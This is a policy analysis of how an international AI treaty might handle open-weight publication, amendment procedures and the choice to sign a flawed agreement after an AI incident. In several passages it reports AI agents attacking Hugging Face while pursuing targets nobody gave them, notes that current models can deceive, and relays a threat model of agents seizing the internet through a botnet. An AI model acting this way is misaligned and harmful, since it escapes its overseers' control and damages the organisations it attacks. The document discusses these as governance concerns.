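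American officials worry more about Chinese open models. In August, 60 per cent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open models, most of them Chinese. Uren takes this figure from a November congressional report, which recommends that the United States build its own open-weight industry. The administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models but has not restricted the models, according to the Hindustan Times article *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A treaty ban on publishing weights would remove the Chinese competition, but it would also forbid the American open-weight industry that the congressional report recommends.

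Chinese companies have won foreign users by giving models away, so a ban on publishing weights would hurt them more than their American rivals. But The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The proposals covered both closed and open models and might apply only to future ones. Z.ai has since published GLM-5.3, so no general ban seems to have followed. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* reports that Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects Beijing will have to face the fact that some models will become dangerous.

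Companies also differ in which models they publish. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their leading models. Alibaba, long a major publisher of open models, kept its best one closed for the first time in 2026, apparently for business reasons. OpenAI and Google have published smaller models while keeping their strongest ones closed. Companies that already keep their best models closed could accept a ban on publishing the most capable models more easily than Moonshot could, and both kinds of company would lobby governments about it.

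A delegation with ten weeks to finish would be unlikely to settle a policy that its own government had not decided. Vague wording would let American negotiators tell Congress that they had restricted Chinese models, and Chinese negotiators tell Moonshot that it could keep publishing weights, without either side lying. As with the September statements, vagueness would also avoid committing countries to a bad rule, but an expiry date would do that better.

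### What publication gives the public and what it risks

Supporters of open weights can point to benefits that no closed service offers. A hospital can run its own copy of an open model without sending patients' data to anyone, and the developer cannot later change or withdraw that copy. Independent researchers can examine the weights directly, which AISI says some safety research requires. Published weights would also help inspectors, because a Chinese or American inspector could test the model without asking its developer. METR could study GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, only on terms that OpenAI accepted.

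Publication also lowers prices. Any company with servers can offer an open model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was less capable. If publication were banned, a country with no leading developer would have to buy access from companies in the two powers that wrote the agreement, on whatever terms they set. This is probably the best argument for openness in a treaty negotiation, because it concerns states that would have to join for the agreement to last.

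Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, thinks this is overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

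An experiment from October supports his concern. When programmers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Firefox's developers could respond by sending users updates sooner. The developer of a closed model could also block such requests and ban the accounts behind them, but nobody can do that for every copy of GLM-5.3.

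Wrongly blocking a release is also easier to correct than wrongly allowing one. If the parties hold back a model that turns out to be harmless, they can let its developer publish it later, though prices will be higher and there will be less research in the meantime. If they allow the release of a model that turns out to help people make biological weapons, they can do nothing about the copies. This argument is strong for models that could cause very serious harm but weak for the great majority, which add little to what people can already download. It also depends on governments lifting a ban once it is unnecessary, and the companies selling closed models would have every reason to ask them to keep it.

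On balance, an agreement should cover the publication of the most dangerous models and leave the rest alone. The sample clause would need only a few additions:

- Publishing the weights of a covered model counts as a transfer to every state. An independent body tests models that may be covered before their developers release them.
- The rule applies to models published after the agreement is signed. If it applied only from entry into force, developers would have a reason to publish everything they could in the meantime.
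- Websites in parties must remove covered models published after that date, but may keep older ones.
- Anyone who trains a model further is responsible for the new version, however little computation the work took.
- A ban on publishing a particular model ends after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless the parties renew it.

These additions would not stop a developer in a country outside the agreement, and the parties would have to agree on a test of what makes a model dangerous. The additions also would not cover theft, because a company whose weights are stolen has not transferred anything. The parties would need a separate duty to guard the weights of covered models.

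## Agreements that cannot be changed in time

A rule against publishing dangerous models needs a test of which models are dangerous, and someone has to revise that test as models improve. Compute thresholds, cluster sizes and lists of restricted research also need revising. Whether the parties can make these changes in time depends largely on the agreement's amendment clause, which ministers are unlikely to spend much time on in the weeks after a crisis.

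If the drafters leave out an amendment clause, Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies default rules, which apply "unless the treaty otherwise provides" (United Nations, *VCLT Articles 39. and 40*, 1980). Every party must be notified of a proposed amendment and may help negotiate it, but the amendment does not bind a party that does not accept it (text held by IHRDA, an African human rights institute). A state that joins later is normally bound by the amended treaty, but by the original one in its dealings with parties that refused the change.

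Suppose 40 states ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and three years later 35 of them lower the limit to 10^23. The other five can still legally train up to the old limit, and a developer who wants to train a model between the two limits can move to one of them. The 35 would foresee this, and some would probably decide not to lower their limit either.

Some proposed amendments are never adopted, such as the 1991 proposal to extend the test ban treaty and Switzerland's 2015 proposal to strengthen the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Scher and colleagues note that states have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. Instead, states adapted the Non-Proliferation Treaty through review conferences and negotiated new treaties to supplement the Outer Space Treaty.

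The usual remedy is to state the duties in the main articles and put numbers and lists in an annex that the parties can change by a faster procedure. The European Commission can revise the 10^25 figure in the AI Act in a similar way, but EU members had already given common institutions authority over them. States writing a new treaty have to create that authority. Two older treaties show how much the details matter.

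### How governments tightened the ozone limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its parties to cut production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The parties can use an adjustment to tighten the limits on a chemical already listed in the treaty, and the adjustment binds all of them without new ratification. To control a chemical that isn't listed, they have to amend the treaty, and the amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

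The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* sets out the adjustment procedure in about 250 words. Parties must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. They must try to reach consensus, and if that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by two thirds of the votes cast. The two thirds must include a majority of the developing countries that have special terms under the treaty and a majority of the other parties. The decision takes effect six months after the UN notifies governments of it, unless the parties choose another date. Any party that voted against the adjustment must comply or leave the treaty.

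The parties used both procedures at their London meeting in June 1990. The original treaty would only have halved CFC consumption from its 1986 level. The London adjustment required cuts to 50 per cent of that level from 1995, 15 per cent from 1997 and zero from 2000, though developing countries could have ten extra years. The parties adopted it on 29 June 1990 and it entered into force about eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). In 1992 they brought the end of CFC consumption forward to 1996. An adjustment of December 1995 also took about eight months to enter into force, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

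The amendment agreed at the same meeting added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and several more CFCs. Governments were free not to ratify it, so the negotiators made refusal expensive. Under UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, a state that has not accepted the controls on a substance counts as a non-party for that substance, and the parties must stop buying it from that state or selling it there. A new fund would pay the extra costs that developing countries incurred by complying, so a developing country that refused would also forgo that money.

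The amendment also changed who could block an adjustment. Until then, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which protected the largest users. The amendment replaced that rule with the requirement for two separate majorities, so developing countries could no longer be outvoted as a group.

By 2018 the parties had adjusted the Protocol seven times and amended it five times. In an AI agreement, lowering a compute threshold would be like tightening the limit on a listed chemical, and the parties could do it by vote. Extending the agreement to something new, such as the computation used to run finished models, would be like adding a chemical and would need ratification. This division seems sensible, because a legislature that accepted limits on training has not necessarily accepted limits on use.

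The ozone parties had an easier task in one respect, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas an AI company that gives up a larger model may have nothing comparable to offer. Even this procedure would be slow for AI, since six months' notice and an eight-month delay after the vote add up to about fourteen months. If algorithmic progress cut the computation needed for a capability threefold each year, that computation would fall 3.6-fold in fourteen months, reducing a tenfold safety margin to less than threefold. An AI agreement could shorten both periods, since they mostly give factories time to adapt.

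### Twenty-seven months to list a nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all chemical weapons and has an annex listing the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors must watch. An ordinary amendment to the convention must be ratified by every state that voted for it, according to the text on FAS's website. Changes to the annex follow a quicker procedure, set out in *CWC treaty article 15*.

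On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, tried to kill the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union had developed during the Cold War. A second exposure, in nearby Amesbury that June, led to a death. The agent was not then listed in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) and OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), a note from the convention's agency, give the dates of the changes to the schedule that followed.

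| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in Salisbury | 4 March 2018 | |
| The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals | 16 October 2018 | 226 |
| The Executive Council recommends the proposal | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| The conference of all parties adopts it | 27 November 2019 | 317 |
| The agency's head notifies the parties | 10 December 2019 | 13 |
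| The change takes effect for all parties | 7 June 2020 | 180 |

Under this procedure, the council's recommendation would have become final if no party had objected within 90 days, but one did. Kimball reports in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia initially opposed the proposal and changed its position after other states accepted additions proposed by Russia. Russia had submitted the first version of its own proposal in November 2018 and a modified one the following September, after talks with the three proposers of the other additions. The conference adopted both proposals on the same day.

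The objection delayed the change by about eight months. Without it, the change could have taken effect around October 2019. But the three governments had already taken more than seven months to make their proposal, and the later steps would have taken about a year even if everyone had agreed. Inexperience may also have slowed the process, since Chemistry World reported that these were the first chemicals the parties had added since the convention took effect in 1997.

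National law can add further delay. The Canada Treaty Series gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes came into force for Canada, eight months after the OPCW's date for all parties. Canada may have needed time to change its own rules. It had co-sponsored one of the proposals, so reluctance is unlikely to explain the delay.

The delay did less harm than it might have, because Novichok was never a legal weapon. According to the OPCW text, the lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The general ban already covered any toxic chemical used to poison people, but Novichok was not subject to routine declaration and inspection. An AI agreement that bans only training above a certain number of operations would have no such general rule. A training run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP would be lawful under a limit of 10^24, whatever the resulting model could do.

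AI systems can change a great deal during a 27-month treaty procedure. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete on its own had been doubling "roughly every four months". At that rate, it would double nearly seven times in 27 months, increasing about a hundredfold. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, it would increase about 15-fold. This comparison is not a forecast that the trend will continue.

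Anthropic's figures for past models show the same problem without relying on projections. In March 2024, its Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people 12 hours. Task length grew 180-fold in less time than governments took to list Novichok. Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in impressive numbers, and a 180-fold increase in task length does not mean a 180-fold increase in danger. But a treaty body that needed 27 months to respond would still be dealing with the models of two years earlier.

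### Thirty days under the MIRI draft

The MIRI team tried to avoid this problem by letting the Director-General, who heads the draft's technical body, immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research when waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either founding member, the United States or China, can block approval.

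Suppose a new method lets developers achieve with 10^23 FLOP what used to take 10^24. On 1 March the Director-General lowers the limit on new training to 10^23. American companies understand the method better than their Chinese rivals do, and American officials would like them to have a few more months to use it. (The countries could equally be reversed.) The officials can ask for another technical study instead of defending this position openly, and at the end of the month the limit returns to 10^24. American companies can then legally train models with up to 10^24 FLOP, and lowering the limit again in June would not undo that training.

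China could still respond by having its inspectors refuse each American training run between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, because inspectors from both countries must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP in writing. This would have almost the same effect as the lower limit. The United States might retaliate by refusing Chinese runs, and useful work would suffer in both countries, but the danger from large training runs would not grow. In this range, the draft favours caution more than you would expect from its voting rule.

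That protection does not cover runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need nobody's approval. If better algorithms made a run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP dangerous, the Director-General could lower the monitoring threshold to 10^21, but a founder that gained from delay could let the change lapse, and no inspector would be on site to refuse the run. The same problem applies to clusters with sixteen or fewer H100-equivalents and to research outside the restricted list. These limits would need the most tightening as algorithms improved.

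The emergency power also has some gaps in its wording:

- Each council member can veto decisions of the technical body, but urgent changes "remain in effect for thirty days". A founder could argue that its veto allows it to cancel a change on the first day.
- Nothing stops the Director-General from reissuing a lapsed change on day 31. If this is allowed, one official can keep a limit in place indefinitely against a founder's wishes. Removing the official would take the agreement of both founders. Either could refuse a second four-year term, though, which might make a Director-General who wanted one more cautious.
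- The power is not restricted to tightening. The requirement of a security risk points that way, but a government could claim that it urgently needed a stronger model to defend itself against cyberattacks.

Short additions to the text could settle all of these points. The larger problem is that the old limit returns if the council does nothing. If an urgent reduction instead stayed in force until the council voted to end it, the member that wanted delay would have to persuade the other. Neither founder would readily give an international official that much power over its companies, but they might accept a six-month reduction that the Director-General could renew once, which would leave time for a real technical study.

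### Reasons to make change difficult

Scher and colleagues see the founders' veto partly as a safeguard against short-term pressure to relax the agreement's limits. They also want careful review because overzealous officials could otherwise impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit.

Easy amendment may also discourage states from joining. A government can study a limit of 10^24 FLOP and decide that its universities and companies can live with it, but that study is of little use if other states can lower the limit to 10^22 a year later. This worry would be particularly serious under the MIRI draft, because most parties have no vote on changes and leaving is very difficult. A departing state must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, surrender its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. The Chemical Weapons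 Convention requires only 90 days' notice. Strict exit terms are understandable if a single defector could endanger everyone, but the harder it is to leave, the more say a state will want over changes. The ozone parties gave developing countries both a collective veto and money.

Legislatures have a similar complaint, because when the US Senate approves a treaty with an adjustment clause, it also accepts future limits it has not seen. Congress reacted to a comparable situation in 1997 by making the president justify each increase in the MTOPS limit. Senators could demand that every change to an AI limit come back to them, which would restore most of the delay the clause was meant to remove. They would have some justification, because a limit that closes a company's main project has large costs, and voters should be able to hold someone responsible for it.

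A fixed range would answer part of the objection. Legislatures could approve in advance any limit between 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP, let the parties vote to move it within that range, and require ratification for anything lower. At 3x progress a year, the parties could keep pace for about 4.2 years. At 16x, they could do so for only 1.7 years, and the legislatures would have to take up the limit again much sooner than they expected.

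Finally, a procedure that makes limits easy to tighten usually makes them easy to loosen. The original ozone treaty, reproduced in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), allowed two thirds of the parties to set aside the 50 per cent cut in CFCs if they represented at least two thirds of total consumption. In London the parties instead decided on a complete phase-out. AI companies would have strong reasons to lobby for higher limits at every meeting, as computer makers did in the 1990s.

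Drafters could require a two-thirds vote to lower a limit and consensus to raise it. But a single state could then block the correction of a mistake, such as a limit that turned out to forbid harmless medical models. Governments that feared being unable to reverse a mistake would be less willing to try a lower limit. An expiry date on each reduction would reassure them, though it would again help any state that gained from delay.

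### Choosing among the designs

Framework conventions are another common way to deal with uncertainty. Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* describes them as treaties that begin with loosely specified duties and fill in the details later through protocols. The Montreal Protocol is a protocol to one such treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments adopted two and a half years earlier. This approach would suit negotiators in a hurry because they could sign the general part quickly and honestly describe it as a beginning.

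Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention may be the most workable option for AI, but they warn that it could turn out ineffective, like many before it. They favour a hybrid with a wide scope and strong, specific obligations on issues where states already agree. After an incident, that might mean a firm duty to report further incidents and a promise to negotiate compute limits. States would still have to negotiate and ratify each protocol. A framework therefore makes it easier to add subjects, but states would also need an adjustment clause to change numbers quickly.

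| Design | Whom a change binds | Speed | How a state can gain delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | States that accept it | No deadline | Refuse to accept |
| Framework convention with protocols | States that ratify each protocol | Two and a half years to the Montreal Protocol | Refuse to ratify |
| Chemical weapons list | All parties | About a year from proposal if nobody objects | Object, which forces a vote |
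| Ozone adjustment | All parties | About 14 months from proposal | Vote no and hope to win |
| Urgent change in the MIRI draft | All parties | Immediate, for thirty days | Withhold approval, if it is a founder |
| Reductions scheduled at signature | All parties | Automatic on the agreed dates | Win a vote to stop them |

The last design borrows from the ozone timetable. An AI agreement could start with a limit of 10^24 FLOP and divide it by three each year unless the parties decided otherwise. The chosen rate would almost certainly be wrong. If algorithms improved 16x a year, the limit would still fall behind, and if they improved only 1.5x, it would become stricter than necessary. But a fixed limit would be right only if algorithms did not improve at all, which is less plausible than either of those rates.

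Scheduled reductions would be especially useful in an agreement with only two decision-makers. Parties to the ozone treaty could outvote a government that wanted delay, but if only the United States and China have votes, either could block a change. A reduction they had both accepted at signature would not need a second agreement. However, they would have to set the rate during the original talks, when they would have the least time to study it but probably the most public pressure to accept one.

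## Whether a flawed agreement is better than none

A government offered a hurried agreement after an AI incident would have little time to improve the text, so it would mostly have to decide whether to sign it despite its flaws. People who have written about AI treaties disagree about whether a government should sign in that situation, largely because they expect different things to happen without a treaty.

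### Who would sign and who would refuse

The main argument for refusing a flawed agreement is that it can defeat its own purpose. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, regard American leadership in AI as a matter of national security and expect other countries to use any limit on American companies to catch up or overtake. They argue that such agreements will "never bind illiberal nations", because states cheat when their security or prosperity is threatened. Detecting violations would require deep access to models, datasets and code, which they think governments are very unlikely to get. They still call dialogue on AI safety wise.

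McBride and Thierer have in mind cheating like the Soviet biological weapons programme, but it is too strong to say that countries would never comply. According to Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Iran mostly complied with the 2015 deal that limited its nuclear programme. It was the United States that withdrew, in 2018. McBride and Thierer also argue that countries could not agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means when people within a single country disagree about it. This is a serious problem for a treaty on how AI systems should behave, but much less of one for a limit on chips or computation, which two governments can measure without sharing any values.

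Scher and colleagues at MIRI start from a much larger estimate of the danger. They accept that their plan has serious drawbacks but think the race is worse, since they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Such answers are weak evidence about an event with no precedent. Still, a government that put the chance at one per cent would have reason to accept considerable drawbacks to reduce it.

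This reasoning supports an agreement that actually stops superintelligence, but its implications for a weak one are less clear. Scher and colleagues defend the harshest parts of their plan by arguing that a less demanding plan would fail. But they also think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, and they would let governments build up to the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. They would therefore probably accept a modest first text if they expected it to lead to a stronger one.

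Some supporters of a treaty think that critics who list a draft's flaws misunderstand how states negotiate. Parties to trade talks begin with a shared aim and a few points they will not concede, then work out the rules as they bargain. Nuclear arms control likewise grew out of many partial treaties over several decades. On this view, uncertainty about the exact limits is no reason to refuse to start talks. That seems right about starting talks, but it is a weaker argument for signing whatever they have produced after ten weeks. It also relies on a shared aim, which the United States and China did not have in September.

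Leicht doubts that the major powers have reason to agree to anything substantial before a crisis. The United States could regulate its AI companies at home if it wanted to, so it needs little from other countries. Verification would expose model weights and training methods that the United States and China increasingly guard as strategic assets. Smaller countries have little leverage, and both powers might suspect them of using a treaty to catch up. Governments also change their priorities faster than they conclude treaties. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical market regulation and almost failed once political leaders realised how much AI mattered.

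The reaction to *We Must Pace the Frontier* fits this account. In that September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and, eventually, global coordination. Alberto, a newsletter writer, says in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and China dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook". Leicht still expects leaders to strike narrow agreements in emergencies, over problems such as AI-assisted pathogens or a rogue state with a dangerous system. The incident channel that the United States and China announced about two weeks after Amodei's essay is a small example.

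Wilkinson and colleagues also expect a crisis to produce rules, because it forces quick decisions and weakens vetoes. They think lasting rules are most likely when institutions and experts are already in place, the cause is clear, and the crisis hurts all the major powers about equally. The Hugging Face break-in met few of these conditions. OpenAI took a week to discover its part in it, the main victim was an American company, and no international agency was responsible. If the next incident is similar, governments are more likely to be offered a weak agreement than a strong one.

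### How a flawed agreement does harm

A flawed agreement can make governments feel safer than they are. If an agreement set a fixed limit on training compute, better algorithms could eventually allow a company to train a dangerous model legally below that limit, and inspectors could truthfully report full compliance. A legislature that received such reports might cut spending on defences against cyberattacks or see no need for stricter national rules. Intelligence agencies would probably be harder to reassure, as American accusations that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention suggest.

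Signing also relieves the pressure that led the parties to negotiate. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a crisis creates only a short opportunity, because attention moves on and opponents regroup. The World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, five years after COVID-19 spread around the world. The researchers judge that its guidance on fair access to vaccines and on paying for preparedness is missing or non-binding. A health minister can now point to this agreement when someone asks for a better one. The 1963 nuclear test ban may have had a similar effect, since it reduced the fallout that had kept the public interested. It is hard to know how much this matters, though, because interest in pandemics had faded well before negotiators finished the text, and might have faded just as much without an agreement.

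If the agreement then fails, its parties may trust each other less than before they signed. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, since leaders also negotiated it in a charged atmosphere after a catastrophe. He argues that they sidelined their experts, whose ideas did not suit the public's wish to punish Germany, and that the treaty destabilised Europe for decades. The comparison is loose because the victors imposed that treaty on a defeated country. It would be closer if an AI system from one country's laboratory killed people in another, and the injured country demanded punitive terms.

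Even a sensible agreement can damage trust if it collapses. Leicht considers the Iran deal much more effective than many other efforts against nuclear proliferation, but it lasted only three years before the United States withdrew, which gave Iranian leaders a good reason to doubt that it would keep another agreement. Any agreement therefore carries some risk of damaging trust. Flaws increase that risk by making collapse more likely, especially when one party believes that another is exploiting the flaws.

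McBride and Thierer's worry that only honest states will comply is most serious when a treaty combines strict limits with weak checks. A party that cheats gains an advantage over those that comply, and the advantage grows as the limit gets stricter. Under an agreement that required inspections but set no limits, a party could still cheat by hiding facilities, but it would not gain this advantage. Such an agreement may therefore be safer than one that sets limits without inspections, although a ban would sound far more impressive after a disaster.

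### How a flawed agreement does good

A limit on AI training can slow development even if some developers get around it. A large company with shareholders and thousands of employees cannot easily keep an illegal project secret, so a ban would probably stop most commercial training above the limit, even if a determined government could evade it. Whether this helps depends on who continues training above the limit. Slowing five companies that publish safety reports would not be worthwhile if it gave the lead to a secret military laboratory.

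A treaty also makes officials and engineers from rival countries meet regularly. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. In Britain, companies and the new National Cyber Security Centre shared information effectively through informal contacts. The attack led to reforms in Britain but to very little internationally, where no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. Governments can set up contacts without a treaty, but the slow start of the US–China incident channel suggests that such arrangements are easy to neglect. A treaty with permanent staff and scheduled meetings would be harder to neglect.

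Even a weak agreement could give inspectors practice that they can't get from a draft. If it let each side visit three of the other's data centres a year, inspectors would learn how long it takes to count chips, which records are easy to falsify, and how much confidential information a visit exposes. Governments could use those lessons in a stronger agreement. Amodei proposes a domestic version, in which each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators with this experience could later train international inspectors, though companies would probably object to giving a rival state's inspectors the same access.

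Finally, a signed agreement gives the parties something to improve. The parties to the Montreal Protocol soon tightened its limits on CFCs, but they could do so by vote. If any one state can block every change, improving a signed agreement may be little easier than negotiating a new one.

### What it costs to have no agreement

In his essay, Amodei worries about what could happen if AI development continues at its present speed, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued targets that nobody had given them. He thinks a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In September, he thought such a group might exist within 6 to 12 months.

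He argues for delay because developers now have something useful to do with the time. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too simple to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believes that if slowing down gained "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and researchers used it well, they could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

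Amodei has a commercial interest in a slowdown. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and a general slowdown could protect a leading firm's position. But it would also delay his own products, and he did not ask for an exemption for his company. His argument only partly supports a treaty. Two of his three steps, outside evaluators and coordination among companies in democracies, do not need China. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". The Indian Express adds that he insists a slowdown must not let China overtake, and that he supports restricting its access to chips.

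A waiting period imposed by the United States alone might gain only a few months. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are middle estimates with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model.

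Even five months is much less than a year or two. A longer domestic slowdown would gain more time, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the American lead over China is only about six months. If so, the United States could not gain a full year and keep its lead unless China cooperated or other measures slowed China down. Both estimates could be wrong, and restrictions on chips might widen the lead.

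Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it would take to make advanced AI safe. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". If making AI safe takes only a year or two, governments can refuse a bad treaty with less risk than if it takes a decade, when they would be relying on a better one being negotiated later.

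Waiting for a better agreement would also mean starting from a worse position. Scher and colleagues warn that more chips will spread in the meantime, that governments may build large secret facilities, which probably don't exist yet, and that someone may train a model that is dangerous simply to run. If negotiations took two extra years while algorithms improved 3x a year, the parties would have to set the training limit one-ninth as high to give the same protection.

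Waiting has some benefits too. Engineers could use the two years to develop inspection devices, and governments could hire people who understand them. Meanwhile, the public would keep getting better AI. McBride and Thierer expect great gains in medicine and science, and Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If AI does speed up medicine in this way and an agreement delays it for a year, people will die who could have been cured. A flawed agreement may cause those deaths without preventing much harm.

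### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation helps to show what the choice depends on. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

In a hypothetical case, a flawed agreement averts 20% of the total loss that agreements could avoid but causes harm equal to 5%, for a net benefit of 15%. A good agreement averts 60%. If governments refuse the flawed one, they have a 30% chance of getting the good one later, so refusing has an expected benefit of 0.3 × 60%, or 18%. If they sign, they have a chance *q* of later improving the text until it is as good, which would avert another 40%. Signing therefore has an expected benefit of 15% + 40% × *q*, which is greater than that of refusing if *q* is above 7.5%.

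Signing would therefore be a mistake only if it cut the chance of a good agreement by more than three quarters, from 30 per cent to below 7.5 per cent. The flawed agreement's benefit is small but certain, whereas the good agreement will probably never arrive. The calculation slightly favours refusal because it assumes that the good agreement has no costs. If the good agreement also cost 0.05, the chance of improvement needed to justify signing would fall below 4 per cent.

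Other inputs give quite different answers. Each row below changes one number and keeps the rest.

| Change | Value of refusing | Value of signing with no improvement | Chance of improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.15 | 7.5% |
| Chance of a good agreement after refusal is 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.15 | None |
| Chance of a good agreement after refusal is 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 37.5% |
| Flawed agreement averts only 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 26% |
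| Flawed agreement costs 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 32.5% |
| Good agreement averts 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 17% |

Someone who shares Leicht's pessimism should put the chance of a good agreement well below 0.3. At 0.25 or less, signing a flawed agreement is better than refusing even if nobody ever improves the text, so pessimism about treaties is a reason to accept a poor one, provided it does more good than harm. McBride and Thierer would probably say that a flawed agreement prevents almost no harm, because rivals would cheat, and causes a great deal. They would probably say much the same about the supposedly good one and refuse both. Someone who fears extinction but thinks that half measures barely help should also hesitate to sign. If the flawed agreement prevents only as much harm as it causes, signing is the better choice only if the text has at least about a 33 per cent chance of being improved,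 which is higher than the chance of getting a good agreement by refusing.

The most important omission is timing. Suppose the avoidable loss is spread evenly over ten years, and a good agreement takes three years to arrive whether or not governments sign the flawed one. The good agreement covers only seven of the ten years, so the value of refusing falls from 0.18 to about 0.13. Signing is then better even with no chance of improvement, provided the flawed agreement works for the whole decade.

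But if the agreement's only useful term is a computing limit with a tenfold margin, which progress at 3x a year would use up in 2.1 years, it prevents a loss of about 0.04 in total and still causes a loss of 0.05. Signing is then better than refusing only if the chance of improving the agreement is above 32 per cent. A limit that becomes outdated can therefore make refusing the better choice. The loss might also come in a single catastrophe, in which case it would matter only whether a working agreement was in force at the time.

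The calculation also treats the world as one decision-maker with one set of losses. But the country that gives up the most may not gain the most safety, and it will weigh its own losses and gains. The drafters can also influence *q*. An expiry date or a procedure for tightening limits by vote makes improvement more likely, so a government that cannot fix anything else in the text should probably fight for those clauses.

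### Which flaws governments could remove in advance

Governments would have a better choice if good drafts existed before the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaty text in separate modules that leaders can combine to suit the incident. Leicht wants proposals "in the drawer" that are narrow enough for leaders to adopt in a crisis meeting at two in the morning. Wilkinson and colleagues call preparing for a crisis "explicitly second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree before anything goes wrong.

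For those who favour drafting an agreement in advance, the best precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added HFCs, a group of gases used in cooling, to the Montreal Protocol. An American-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments would accept it. This shows that a good draft can still be used years later, but it is weaker evidence about emergencies. The Kigali negotiators were amending a treaty with an established organisation and almost three decades of practice, and were not responding to a sudden disaster.

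Scope is the easiest part to settle in advance. Lawyers could decide now whether publishing a model's weights counts as a transfer, whether post-training counts towards a computing limit, and which incidents require a call to the other side. Answering these questions takes patience more than secret information, and a mistake does little harm while the text is still a draft. Governments could also test the wording in the scenario exercises that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, with one team looking for ways around it.

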